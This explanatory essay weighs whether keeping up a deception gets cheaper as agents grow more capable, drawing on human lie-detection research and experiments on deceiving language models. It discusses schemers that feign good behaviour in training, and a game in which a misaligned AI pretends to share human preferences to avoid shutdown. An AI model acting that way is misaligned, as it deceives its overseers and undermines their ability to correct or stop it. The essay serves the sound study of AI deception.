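# Does Sustained Deception Get Cheaper or Costlier as Agents Become More Capable?

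## What it costs to keep a deception going

The cost of deception is whatever an agent gives up to make others believe something false and keep believing it. The agent may be a person, a firm, a spy service or an AI system. Psychologists have measured part of this cost in the laboratory, and game theorists have modelled another part. AI safety researchers took up the subject later, out of a practical worry that a language model might hide its aims from the people who train it. If it did, it would matter a good deal whether hiding them was costly. Nobody has settled whether the costs shrink or grow as agents become more capable.

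Intuitively, greater capability could make deception either easier or harder. A more capable agent can invent lies faster and forgets less, but if its listeners are also more capable, they can check more of what they hear.

### Lies, deceptions and deceptions that last

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. The statement may still turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Sartre, in which a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is in fact there. A statement can also be a lie even if the listener doesn't believe it.

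To deceive is to cause or maintain a false belief in another for the deceiver's own ends, with or without lying. True statements are often enough. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. The traditional definition covered only new false beliefs, and several philosophers have widened it to include keeping someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. Most of the work in a long deception is maintaining false beliefs in this way.

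The phrase "for the deceiver's own ends" is hard to apply to machines because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) avoids this problem with a functional definition. Roughly, one player has an incentive to deceive another if it gains by influencing the other's decision, if that incentive would disappear were the other to see the truth directly, and if the other would then act differently. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes a similar approach and defines sustained deception as a sequence of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth, to the sender's actual or potential benefit. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intention in the definition but infers it from behaviour, so that an agent intends the outcomes that gave it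 sufficient reason to choose one policy over another. The choice of definition matters little to the question of cost, because an agent that has to maintain a false belief in others must use some resources to do so, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions of its own.

A sustained deception has to hold up through many later questions, actions or meetings, while a single false answer is finished once given. The wartime double agent Juan Pujol García, codenamed GARBO, kept up a sustained one. MI5's *Agent GARBO*, a history by the British security service he later worked for, describes him in Lisbon with a guidebook to England and some library magazines, writing reports to the Germans as if from London and inventing sub-agents. By the end he and his MI5 partner had 27 of them, each with a full life story, and The Cipher Brief, a security news site, calls the workload of maintaining the fiction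 "staggering". Any one of the reports would have been easy to write on its own, but it took work to make each new one consistent with all the others.

### Five costs

Producing the lie comes first. People usually take longer over a false answer than a true one, and Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, give the standard reasons: a liar must call up the truth and hold it back, while also watching whether the listener seems convinced. (They found that three language models, too, generated more text in reasoning towards an answer under instructions to lie than under instructions to be truthful.)

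A liar must also keep its story consistent, which means remembering what it has said and to whom, and fitting each new statement to the old ones. People do some of this work even when nobody is questioning them. Bedrov and Gable (2023), in *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, surveyed 299 people who were keeping a negative personal secret. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.5 for the effort invested over the past week, 4.4 for how often they had thought about the secret, and 4.1 for how often they had had to lie to those closest to them. These are self-reports, and not every secret involves a deception. The burden could also grow through a mechanism proposed in Lane and Wegner's preoccupation model. As the review *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes it, suppressing a secret makes it intrude more often, which prompts more suppression.

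Third, keeping up a deception uses computation that is then unavailable for the task at hand. Alignment theorists emphasize this for schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, because a schemer must reason about that goal on top of its assigned work.

The remaining two costs arise only if someone discovers the deception. One is the penalty, which the deceiver should weight by the chance of incurring it. The other is lost future trust, meaning the value of everything others would have offered had they kept believing the deceiver. This loss may be zero for a swindler passing through town, but a supplier with one large customer could lose that customer's business.

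### How long a lie survives

Let *p* be the probability that a lie is detected in any one round of questioning. If *p* stays the same and the rounds are independent, the lie survives *T* rounds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2%, the lie has only about a 13% chance of lasting 100 rounds, compared with about 82% if *p* is 0.2%.

| Detection probability per round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds | Survives 1,000 rounds |
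|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.2% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.02% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

The 82% repeats along the diagonal because, when *p* is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *T*. To last ten times as long with the same chance of survival, a liar needs a *p* one-tenth as large.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied this kind of reasoning to conspiracies, where any member can expose the secret. If each of *N* members has a chance *p* of leaking in a year, the group's chance of exposure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes holds *N* constant for conspiracies that need continual upkeep, the case closest to a sustained deception. A *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups that grow or shrink and did not affect the constant case. Grimes estimated *p* from real scandals and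 got very different values. For the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (at most 30,000 people, six years to exposure), *p* was about 4 in a million per person per year. For the FBI's faulty forensic science (about 500 people, also six years), it was about sixty times higher.

Grimes chose head counts to make the conspirators look better at keeping secrets, and the sample includes only deceptions that were exposed, so the estimates don't show how long a typical deception lasts. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is the main danger for a liar working alone.

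The most important assumption is the one that Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls "memoryless", meaning that how long a deception has lasted does not affect *p*, its chance of being detected in the next round. This could easily be wrong in either direction. A longer story offers more to contradict, which raises *p*, but an audience that has stopped checking lowers it. Even if *p* is fixed for each liar, more liars stay undetected in a mixed population than if everyone had the average *p*. Suppose half of all liars have a *p* of 2% and half 0.2%. After 100 rounds, about 48% are still undetected, compared with 33% if everyone had a *p* of 1.1%, and about six in seven of those still undetected are the skilled ones. Long-lived deceptions are therefore a poor guide to how hard deception is for other liars.

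The same arithmetic puts the five costs together. Call the upkeep per round *u* (production, consistency and diverted computation) and the loss on exposure *L* (penalty and trust). If the deception stops when someone exposes it, the expected cost over *T* rounds is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*] × (*u*/*p* + *L*).

Suppose a deception runs for up to 100 rounds, with upkeep of *u* = 1 per round and a loss of *L* = 100 if the liar is caught. If the chance of being caught in each round is *p* = 2%, expected upkeep is about 43 and expected losses are about 87, for a total of 130. At *p* = 0.2%, expected losses drop to 18, but expected upkeep rises to 91 because the lie lasts longer. The total is then 109, so making the liar ten times harder to catch lowers it by only about a sixth. If upkeep were 5 per round, the same improvement would raise the total from about 304 to 472. The better liar also benefits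 from the lie for longer, which may well make up for the extra upkeep.

### What "more capable" can mean

Capability here means how well an agent performs across demanding tasks. The deceiver, the audience, or both may become more capable, and how hard it is to keep a deception going depends on the capability gap between them. The double agent GARBO once reported that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". Anyone who knew the city's drinking habits would have caught the mistake, but it did no harm because his German controller did not know them.

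Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, built a simulation that makes some of this explicit. Agents share a common pool, deceivers pretend to contribute to it, and interrogators hunt for deceivers. The cost of deceiving is a cognitive load plus a "leakage" of evidence:

cost = (1 − skill) × [(agents to convince) × (1 − trust) + (interrogators) × (punishment)].

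Suppose there are 80 agents to convince, trust stands at 0.9, and five interrogators each impose a punishment of 0.8. The cost to a deceiver with a skill of 0.5 is 6. At a skill of 0.75, the cost halves to 3, and it would take 20 interrogators instead of five to bring it back to 6. The cost approaches zero as skill approaches its maximum. Sarkadi and colleagues write that "deception is optimal if you are good at it," and in the simulations deception took over the population even with the most effective kind of interrogator present.

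That last result follows almost directly from how the model defines cost. The whole cost is multiplied by a factor that depends on the deceiver's skill, and that factor is zero for a perfect deceiver. In the model, interrogators can become more numerous or punish more harshly, but they can't get better at detecting lies. The model clearly expresses the intuition that more capable agents can deceive more easily, but it can't test that intuition against the rival one because it doesn't include an audience that improves.

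The effort a lie takes can be measured in absolute terms or as a share of the agent's budget. If a lie takes a language model 200 extra reasoning tokens (the pieces of text it generates while working towards an answer), that is 20% of a 1,000-token budget but only 0.2% of a 100,000-token budget. A more capable agent with a larger budget might therefore use more tokens on each lie but a smaller share of its budget.

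Another approach is to compare the cost of a deception with its gain. Ward and colleagues use a small game in which a human decides whether to shut down an AI that may or may not share human preferences. An AI that does not share them gets 1 for refusing to help and −1 for helping, plus 10 if it stays on or −10 if the human shuts it down. Against a human who shuts down unhelpful systems, pretending to share the human's preferences therefore loses the AI 2 points and gains it 20. It should still pretend even if the cost doubled. Cyber-defenders who run decoy servers make a similar comparison. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes a "Deception Exchange Rate", which relates the resources an intruder wastes on a decoy, weighted by their importance to the mission, to what the decoy costs the defender. The measurements so far cover only the defender's side, so the ratio is still unknown.

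### Cost, rate and success

How hard it is to keep a deception going, how often an agent chooses to deceive, and how often the deception works are separate questions, but people regularly use evidence about one in arguments about the others.

The deception rate, the share of test cases in which a model deceives, depends on the situation and on what the tester counts. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which four AI agents choose among four rooms. Only one agent knows which room is deadly, and it is not instructed to deceive. The deception rate ranged from 6% to 100% across eight frontier models. When the experimenters told all the agents that one of them knew the deadly room, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. Those models were presumably as able to deceive as before, but the other agents now had a reason to be suspicious.

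Casey and colleagues count leaving others uninformed as deception, though some philosophers would call it keeping people in the dark instead. Grok 4.6 scored 100% on this measure, but in 69% of its runs it only stayed silent or went along with a plan that put another agent in the deadly room. Doing so takes almost no effort, so a high rate on this measure is little evidence about whether lying has become easy.

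Skill at deception also doesn't show an inclination to deceive. Newer language models do much better than older ones on tests of inducing false beliefs, but the tests generally give them that goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that such results show that models can deceive but don't establish where the aim came from.

Success can also vary independently of how often a model deceives. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six language models bid for contracts from a client, itself a language model, that could not check their claims. In single-round bidding, the models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 98% of sessions and won at most 12% of the contracts. When explicitly permitted to deceive, all six put more falsehoods into their bids, but no win rate changed by more than four percentage points. The models then reflected on a past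 session and rewrote their strategies. With deception permitted, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56%. Its deception rate was already 94%, so it had almost no room to deceive more often, but its bids became more effective. A win rate is only a rough measure of successful deception, though, because a client can believe every word of a bid and still prefer the other one.

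## The mental effort of lying in people

Psychologists measure the effort of lying mostly by timing people's answers. If a false answer requires more mental steps than a true one, it should take longer, and the extra reaction time gives a rough measure of the extra work. For language models, the nearest counterpart is the number of extra reasoning tokens. Many of the psychologists wanted to catch liars rather than measure their effort, so they concentrated on differences that an observer could use.

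### From the question to the lie

Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory, which Walczyk and colleagues set out most fully in 2014, describes lying in four stages. Suppose a woman asks her husband where he was on Tuesday evening, and he was at the casino. The question brings the truth to mind, usually without effort, and an honest answer would require little more than that. To lie, he first decides whether to do so and what sort of lie to tell. He then constructs a lie that fits what his wife already knows, while holding back the truth. Finally, he delivers it, trying to act sincere and watching her for signs of doubt.

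In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) call Walczyk and colleagues' theory the most elaborate cognitive theory of deception. Walczyk and colleagues expect the extra effort of lying to vary. A lie should be easier when the liar has rehearsed it and harder when the truth is deeply entrenched, as one's own name is. Motivation also matters, because it determines how much effort the liar is willing to put in. They also allow that telling the truth could sometimes be harder than lying.

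Lying may draw on three general mental abilities. Working memory, the small store for what a person has in mind, has to hold the truth and the lie together. Inhibition keeps the liar from saying the truth. Task switching lets the liar move between honest and deceptive answers. People differ in all three, so if lying depends on these abilities, it should take more effort for some people than for others.

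The truth may help people construct a lie as well as get in the way, though most theorists have treated it as an obstacle. When Walczyk and colleagues asked people in 2003 how they had come up with their lies, 70% said they had started from the truth for open-ended questions, and 76% said they had given the opposite of the true answer for yes/no questions. Because people are often wrong about how their own minds work, Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere tested the same idea using reaction times in *Lying relies on the truth* (2014).

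Debey and colleagues had 26 students answer questions such as "Are you a student?" on a screen. The colour of the key word told them whether to lie. A distracting YES or NO appeared above and below that word, and the students were supposed to ignore it. They lied faster and made fewer mistakes when the distracting words gave the true answer than when they gave the false one, even though the false one was the answer they had to give. This is probably because they needed to find the truth before they could reverse it, and the distractors helped them do so. The effect grew in a further experiment when the researchers showed the true answer more often.

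Duran and colleagues also found physical evidence of the effort of lying. They had people answer by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards a "yes" or a "no" in the corners of a large screen. When people lied, their arms veered towards the true answer on the way to the false one.

If lying requires finding the truth and then doing something more, a very able liar could speed up every step and still take longer to lie than to be honest. The extra time would disappear only if the liar no longer needed the truth, which thorough rehearsal might make possible. The distractor experiments used yes/no questions, where the lie is the other answer, so they may exaggerate how much liars depend on the truth when they have to make something up.

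### How much longer a lie takes

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 computerised studies with 3,307 participants, who each gave both true and false answers. The studies used four kinds of task. The delays in the table come from the 90 studies with available average times.

| Task | Studies | How participants lie | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield lie test | 55 | A cue, such as the colour of the text, tells them when to lie | 180 ms |
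| Concealed Information Test | 34 | They deny recognising something they know, such as a detail of a mock crime | 49 ms |
| Differentiation of Deception | 16 | They lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another | 106 ms |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | 9 | They sort a true event from their lives under the same key as false statements | 149 ms (3 studies) |

Across all the tasks, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers. The standardised effect size, *d*, was 1.256. This is the average delay divided by the standard deviation of the delay, so it reflects how consistent the delay is from person to person much more than how long it lasts. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. When Suchotzki and colleagues added 23 hypothetical studies to correct for this, *d* fell to 1.049, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.930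 to 1.169. If delays are roughly normally distributed, about 85% of people are slower when they lie.

None of the 114 studies found that telling the truth took significantly longer than lying, but Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded one outlier that did. Participants in that study rarely used the "yes" key and pressed it only when telling the truth, so their unfamiliarity with it could have slowed their truthful answers.

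The size of the effect varied widely between studies, and about 84% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The effect was smaller in the Implicit Association Test (*d* = 0.822) than in the other tasks. It was also smaller, though still large, when participants were told to lie as convincingly as possible. Motivated liars may have concentrated harder and lied faster, or they may have slowed their true answers to hide the difference. Pooled results can't separate these explanations, and only the first would make lying easier.

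The same problem affects the most dramatic result in the meta-analysis. In 17 further studies, experimenters told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, and *d* dropped to 0.128, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would be easy to conclude that a bit of know-how makes lying free. But one of the standard tricks is to delay true answers. A liar who does this works as hard on each lie as before and also has to keep up a false rhythm when telling the truth, so the total effort may well go up while the visible sign disappears. (Nine of the 17 studies also used the Implicit Association Test, which may be easier to fake than the others.)

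The evidence for a delay in conversation is less clear. Two older meta-analyses of interview studies found almost none, with effect sizes of 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute this to poor measurement, since the experimenters often used stopwatches and took few readings, but they accept that their own result may not apply to face-to-face interviews.

In *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, Brennan and Hutchison (2025) tested lying in a form closer to ordinary speech. Students answered short personal questions aloud, such as "What is your dream car?", after a cue to lie or tell the truth. In two experiments, with 75 and 155 students, lies began between 181 and 455 milliseconds later than truths, depending on the experiment and condition. Most of these delays are longer than those in the button-pressing tasks. This may be because inventing an answer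 takes more work than reversing a "yes", though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Giving the liar something else to do

If lying uses up a limited mental capacity, a second task should impair liars more than honest people. Some researchers have proposed that police interviewers exploit this, for instance by giving suspects another task while they answer. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 studies with 792 participants to test whether extra load widens the gap between lies and truths. In twelve studies, the load was an additional task, such as remembering a string of letters. The others used time pressure, stress, lack of sleep, a foreign language or a tiring task beforehand.

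Lying took longer than telling the truth with or without the load, but the load did not widen the gap. Without load, truths took 1,019 milliseconds on average and lies 1,205. With load, truths took 1,054 and lies 1,201. The gap shrank from 186 to 147 milliseconds (*d* went from 1.45 to 1.28) because truths got slower. Load significantly widened the gap in only two studies and narrowed it in eight.

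The evidence that load narrows the gap is not very strong. The narrowing was close to zero in the ten published studies and came mostly from the eleven unpublished ones. It was also strongest in the three studies that used a foreign language, which would slow anyone down. The finding that load fails to widen the gap is better supported.

"Load theory" often refers to two claims. The first is that lying normally takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and Verschuere and colleagues regard their results as further support for it. The second is that lying leaves so little spare mental capacity that any additional demand mainly impairs lying. They found no support for this second claim. They tentatively suggest that telling the truth is normally quick because the answer comes to mind at once, and that a heavy load removes this advantage, much as a traffic jam removes a fast car's advantage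 over a slow one.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that people retrieve the truth before they lie. If load slows that retrieval, it should slow lies by the same amount, but on average it didn't slow them at all. Perhaps people prioritized the lie and did worse on the second task, in which case reaction times would miss part of the effort. Verschuere and colleagues mention poorer performance on the second task as a possible clue to lying.

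Brennan and Hutchison had their students memorise a pattern of dots before each set of questions. In their smaller experiment, lies took 353 milliseconds longer than truths with a difficult pattern and 181 milliseconds longer with an easy one. The wider gap fits the load hypothesis, but most of the increase came from truths being 144 milliseconds faster with the difficult pattern, which the hypothesis does not predict. Lies were only 28 milliseconds slower. In the larger experiment the gaps were 436 and 455 milliseconds, with no significant difference between them.

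The reaction-time data don't undermine the basic finding that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, but they don't establish that mental load impairs lying much more than truth-telling. This matters for the question of capability because, if load did impair lying much more, spare mental capacity would be the obvious thing that makes a good liar.

### What practice changes

Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, trained people to lie and then checked whether the training lasted. Their 42 participants took the Sheffield lie test with questions about what they had done that day, such as "Did you drink water?" Everyone began by lying on half the questions. In a training phase of 540 trials, one group lied on 75% of the questions, one on 50% and one on 25%. All three groups then lied on half the questions again.

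The experimenters used two sets of questions. On the balanced set, everyone lied half the time throughout. On the practised set, which was used for training, the frequent liars always lied during the training phase and the frequent truth-tellers never did. The table shows how much longer, on average, people took to lie than to tell the truth, in milliseconds.

| Share of lies in training | Balanced set: before | During | After | Practised set: before | After |
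|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

While people were lying most of the time, even their lies about the balanced questions came to take little extra effort. This benefit disappeared when they returned to an even mix of lies and truths. The groups then differed only on the practised questions, where the frequent liars ended up with almost no delay when lying. That result is tentative because the groups already differed somewhat on these questions beforehand, and the change in reaction times was not statistically significant, although the change in errors was.

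Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, trained people more intensively on a single lie. Their 48 participants denied their own name, birth date and hometown and claimed another person's. After a first round, 16 of them did an unrelated task, 16 were told that slow answers gave them away and that they should speed up, and 16 got the same instruction plus 360 practice trials. The gap in response time between lies and truths did not change in the control group. It fell from 112 to 63 milliseconds with instruction alone and from 109 to 16 with training, after which it was no longer statistically significant. With only 16 people in the training group, the data are still consistent with a remaining gap of up to about 39 milliseconds. But a person's own name is about as entrenched as a truth can be, and 360 practice trials were enough to remove most of the extra time it took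 to deny it.

The participants practised on the same three facts they were tested on, so they may not have become better liars in general. In an earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues, practice made lies faster, but the gap in speed between lies and truths remained. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suspect the gap remained because the participants alternated between blocks of lies and blocks of truths, which would have undone the training each time. The dispute was still open when *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (2021) reviewed it.

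A liar with a cover story can therefore answer the questions he expects with almost no effort. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (2019) describes how liars had more trouble than truth-tellers when interviewers asked them to do something unexpected, such as drawing the layout of the place where they claimed to have been. Preparation helps to the extent that the liar can predict the questions. A more able liar might predict more of them, though a more able questioner might then ask different ones.

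Someone who keeps up a deception for a long time usually tells the truth about most things, since true details make the story believable. This resembles the group that lied a quarter of the time, whose lies became slower during training. If this result holds outside the laboratory, lying sparingly, which seems safest, also takes the most effort per lie, while a compulsive liar may find each lie easy but get caught sooner.

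Repetition may also wear down the discomfort of lying. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that lying can be more emotional than telling the truth, even about neutral matters, so part of the delay they measured may come from arousal instead of thinking. In one brain-imaging study, 55 people advised a partner on how much money was in a glass jar of pennies. The advisers became more dishonest over 60 rounds when misleading the partner earned them money, but not when it benefited the partner at their expense. Nobody learned during the game what they had earned, so growing familiarity with the rewards probably doesn't explain the increase.

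In the 25 advisers whose brains the researchers scanned, regions associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less and less to the same amount of self-serving dishonesty. A sharper drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next round. The researchers did not measure whether the lies also became easier to produce.

### How children become able to lie

These experiments measure only how quickly adults lie, since all the participants already know how. Very young children often cannot lie yet, so researchers can study what happens as they acquire the ability.

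Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, trained three-year-olds in theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and wishes. They chose the children using a hiding game, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups. An experimenter who had not been looking asked where it was and picked the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup. The researchers kept 42 children who pointed to the right cup all ten times, even though it meant losing a sticker they wanted.

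They then assigned the children at random to one of two kinds of lessons, six sessions in all. In the theory-of-mind lessons, a child might open a pencil box, find something other than pencils inside, and have to say what another person would expect to find there. The control lessons were about quantities. When the children returned to the task with the cups, those who had learned about beliefs were more likely to lie than the others. The difference lasted for more than a month.

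This is one of the few experiments in which greater capability clearly caused more deception, but it measured how often the children deceived, not how much effort it took. The children were presumably physically able to point to an empty cup all along, but they seem to have lacked the idea that the experimenter would believe them. Below some level of understanding, deception is impossible, regardless of effort.

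Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 children, who averaged just under four years old at the start. They gave the children no training and tested them three times, about four months apart. Children with better inhibitory control went on to lie more. So did children who understood that people can want different things, and that people don't know information they haven't had access to. Neither working memory nor an understanding of false beliefs predicted later lying.

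The finding about false beliefs is surprising given the pencil box training. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues selected children who had never lied in the game, while Zhao and colleagues followed a broader group, many of whom may already have been able to lie. The lessons could also have worked by teaching something other than false beliefs, since the training experiment didn't isolate which part of them mattered. Other studies have found a small but real association between theory of mind and lying. Each also seems to influence the other. In Zhao and colleagues' data, early lying predicted a later gain in one part of theory of mind, and Ding's group later found that teaching children to deceive in the cup game improved their theory of mind.

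The result for working memory fits the task, because pointing to a cup leaves the child with nothing to remember. Covering up a lie in later statements is more demanding. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (2022) summarises earlier research that linked it to a more advanced skill, reasoning about what one person thinks another person believes. Different parts of a deception may require different abilities, and a short game can only test the simpler ones.

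### Lies that nobody ordered

One objection to the reaction-time studies is that many of the participants' false answers were neither lies nor deceptions by the definitions used here. A computer told participants when to say something false, the experimenter knew it was false, and little happened if they did it badly. Suchotzki and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own work.

This could bias the results in either direction. Someone who lies on instruction skips the decision to lie, and a person facing a computer has no listener to watch. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying in Offenders* (2016) makes this point about its own task, and concludes that bringing the truth to mind and constructing the lie were enough to produce a clear delay. Real lies would then take more effort than laboratory ones. On the other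 hand, laboratory liars often have to switch between lying and honesty every few seconds with no chance to prepare, which is much harder than telling a spouse a lie prepared on the drive home.

Some theorists go further and reject the idea that lying is generally harder than telling the truth. McCornack and colleagues' Information Manipulation Theory II, as *When deception becomes easy* (2015) summarises it, holds that lying does not always need more mental resources. For example, a guest who disliked dinner may find it easier to say it was delicious than to word an honest answer carefully. Experiments that instruct people to lie about whether they drank water today would never reveal this, because the true answer is always the easier one.

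When people choose for themselves whether to lie, the results are mixed. In the three experiments of *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting certain numbers, so they could cheat without any risk of being caught. Some had to remember up to eleven letters at the same time. The memory load made people more honest, as one would expect if cheating takes effort. But Suchotzki and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who could earn money by deceiving did so more when they were tired or in a hurry.

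Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, discusses a possible reconciliation by Speer and colleagues, in which people who are usually honest need self-control to cheat, and people who usually cheat need it to be honest. For a habitual liar, deciding to tell the truth could therefore take more effort than deciding to lie, even if each lie still took a little longer to put together.

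All this makes the reaction-time figures less reliable as estimates of how much effort a real lie takes. They are better evidence about the mental processes involved in lying, because the delay appears in four different tasks, for both spoken and typed answers, and for participants with and without a special motive to succeed.

### More able liars

Few of these studies compare more able adults with less able ones. Suchotzki and colleagues recommend measuring working memory, inhibition and task switching separately to see how each relates to the delay. The most relevant result comes from Maldonado and colleagues (2018), whose experiment was the model for Brennan and Hutchison's. Under a heavy mental load, participants with less working memory were easier to catch than those with more. This result concerns detection rather than speed, so it doesn't contradict the finding that load fails to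 widen the reaction-time gap, since a person can start answering as promptly as usual and still give a worse answer.

Lying still seems to take extra mental effort for people with experience of crime. The offenders in the study of psychopathic traits were substantially slower when they lied than when they told the truth, and made nearly twice as many errors. The study had no comparison group of non-offenders, so the difference may have been smaller than it would be in other people.

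Thinking faster overall would shorten the extra time a lie takes, but not as a percentage of the time needed to tell the truth. The averages from Verschuere and colleagues are 1,019 milliseconds for a truth and 1,205 for a lie. Someone twice as quick at every mental step would need about 510 and 603, so the delay would fall from 186 milliseconds to 93, but a lie would still take 18% longer. To reduce that percentage, the liar has to get better specifically at the additional steps that lying requires, or rehearse until those steps are no longer needed.

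At 115 milliseconds each, a thousand lies add less than two minutes in total, and even at the longest delay in Brennan and Hutchison's experiments they add less than eight. Producing a lie therefore adds very little to the upkeep *u* in the formula for expected cost. Slowness could matter more through the detection probability *p*, because listeners may notice it. In both experiments, the people who judged the recordings were better at spotting lies from students who lied slowly, though in the smaller experiment this held only under heavy load. A more able liar who answers without hesitation would then gain mainly by being harder to catch, and would save almost no effort.

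Reaction time covers only the moments before an answer begins, though. Most participants were also young adults, many of them students, and their abilities span a narrow range, so the results are weak evidence about a far more capable agent, or even a professional spy. The tasks also treat each lie as complete once the participant has pressed a key or said a word, so they don't measure the effort of keeping a story consistent over time, as the husband who was at the casino must do when he has to remember next month what he said about Tuesday.

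## The reasoning that language models spend on lying

Response time is a poor measure of a language model's effort because it depends so much on the hardware. Researchers instead count reasoning tokens, the tokens that a reasoning model is trained to write as it works through a problem before answering.

### Tokens in place of seconds

De Varda and colleagues (described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*) gave reasoning models and human volunteers the same seven kinds of problems, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* a correlation of 0.97 between the average human time and the average token count for each kind of problem. The correlation averaged 0.57 across individual problems of the same kind, so human times account for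 roughly a third of the variation in token counts among those problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar match for problems about finding the best explanation, even after accounting for the extra time it takes to read longer questions.

These results show that token counts rise with problem difficulty, but critics doubt that they measure how much reasoning a problem requires. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in one condition removed them. Accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. They suggest that the model was trained on longer worked solutions for harder problems and reproduces that pattern. Hu and Wang think the match is more than stylistic, because harder arithmetic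 produced longer traces in 47 of their 48 comparisons, though they still call token count a coarse proxy.

This dispute has limited bearing on how much compute a lie takes, because a model that writes 200 unnecessary tokens before lying still uses compute to generate them. But a developer could more easily train the model to omit those tokens than to omit tokens the lie depends on.

A long trace can also mean that a model is struggling with the task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people's and models' attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, probably because some people gave up early. The models showed the reverse, with longer traces on failed attempts. A longer trace before a lie may therefore reflect confusion about what to do rather than more work on the lie.

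Token counts can entirely miss the computation involved in lying. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, as it lied about the capital of Australia. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. While processing these tokens, the model's middle layers already favoured "Sydney" and "Melbourne". When Huan and colleagues disabled parts of the network at those positions, the model often told the truth instead. The model processes the formatting tokens through the same layers whether it lies or not, so a one-word lie takes it no more computation than a one-word truth, even though the computation is different.

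### How much longer the traces get

Morales and colleagues measured how much lying lengthens a model's reasoning trace. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some required applying a stated rule to a case, others concerned matters of fact, such as how most people define fraud, and the rest concerned what someone ought to do. Each model answered every question in three roles: a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, and a "bullshitter" who answers without regard for truth. In every role, they told it to think step by step and then give only a letter. The models started afresh with each question, and the analysis covers between 11 and 20 passes through the full set.

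When told to answer truthfully, the models gave the right answer at least 99.9% of the time, and when told to lie, they gave a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time. Morales and colleagues excluded the answers that didn't follow the instructions. The table gives average trace lengths as geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long traces.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens for a truth compared with a lie | Lie as a multiple of truth | Answer without regard for truth, as a multiple of truth |
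|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | about 4 billion | 10.3% fewer | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 9 billion | 68.0% fewer | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 50.9% fewer | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The increase in token use when models lie does not consistently rise or fall with model size. It is largest for Qwen, the middle-sized model, and the much larger GPT-OSS falls between the other two. The models come from three developers who trained them differently, so even a consistent ordering by size would have been weak evidence about capability. All three are also far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

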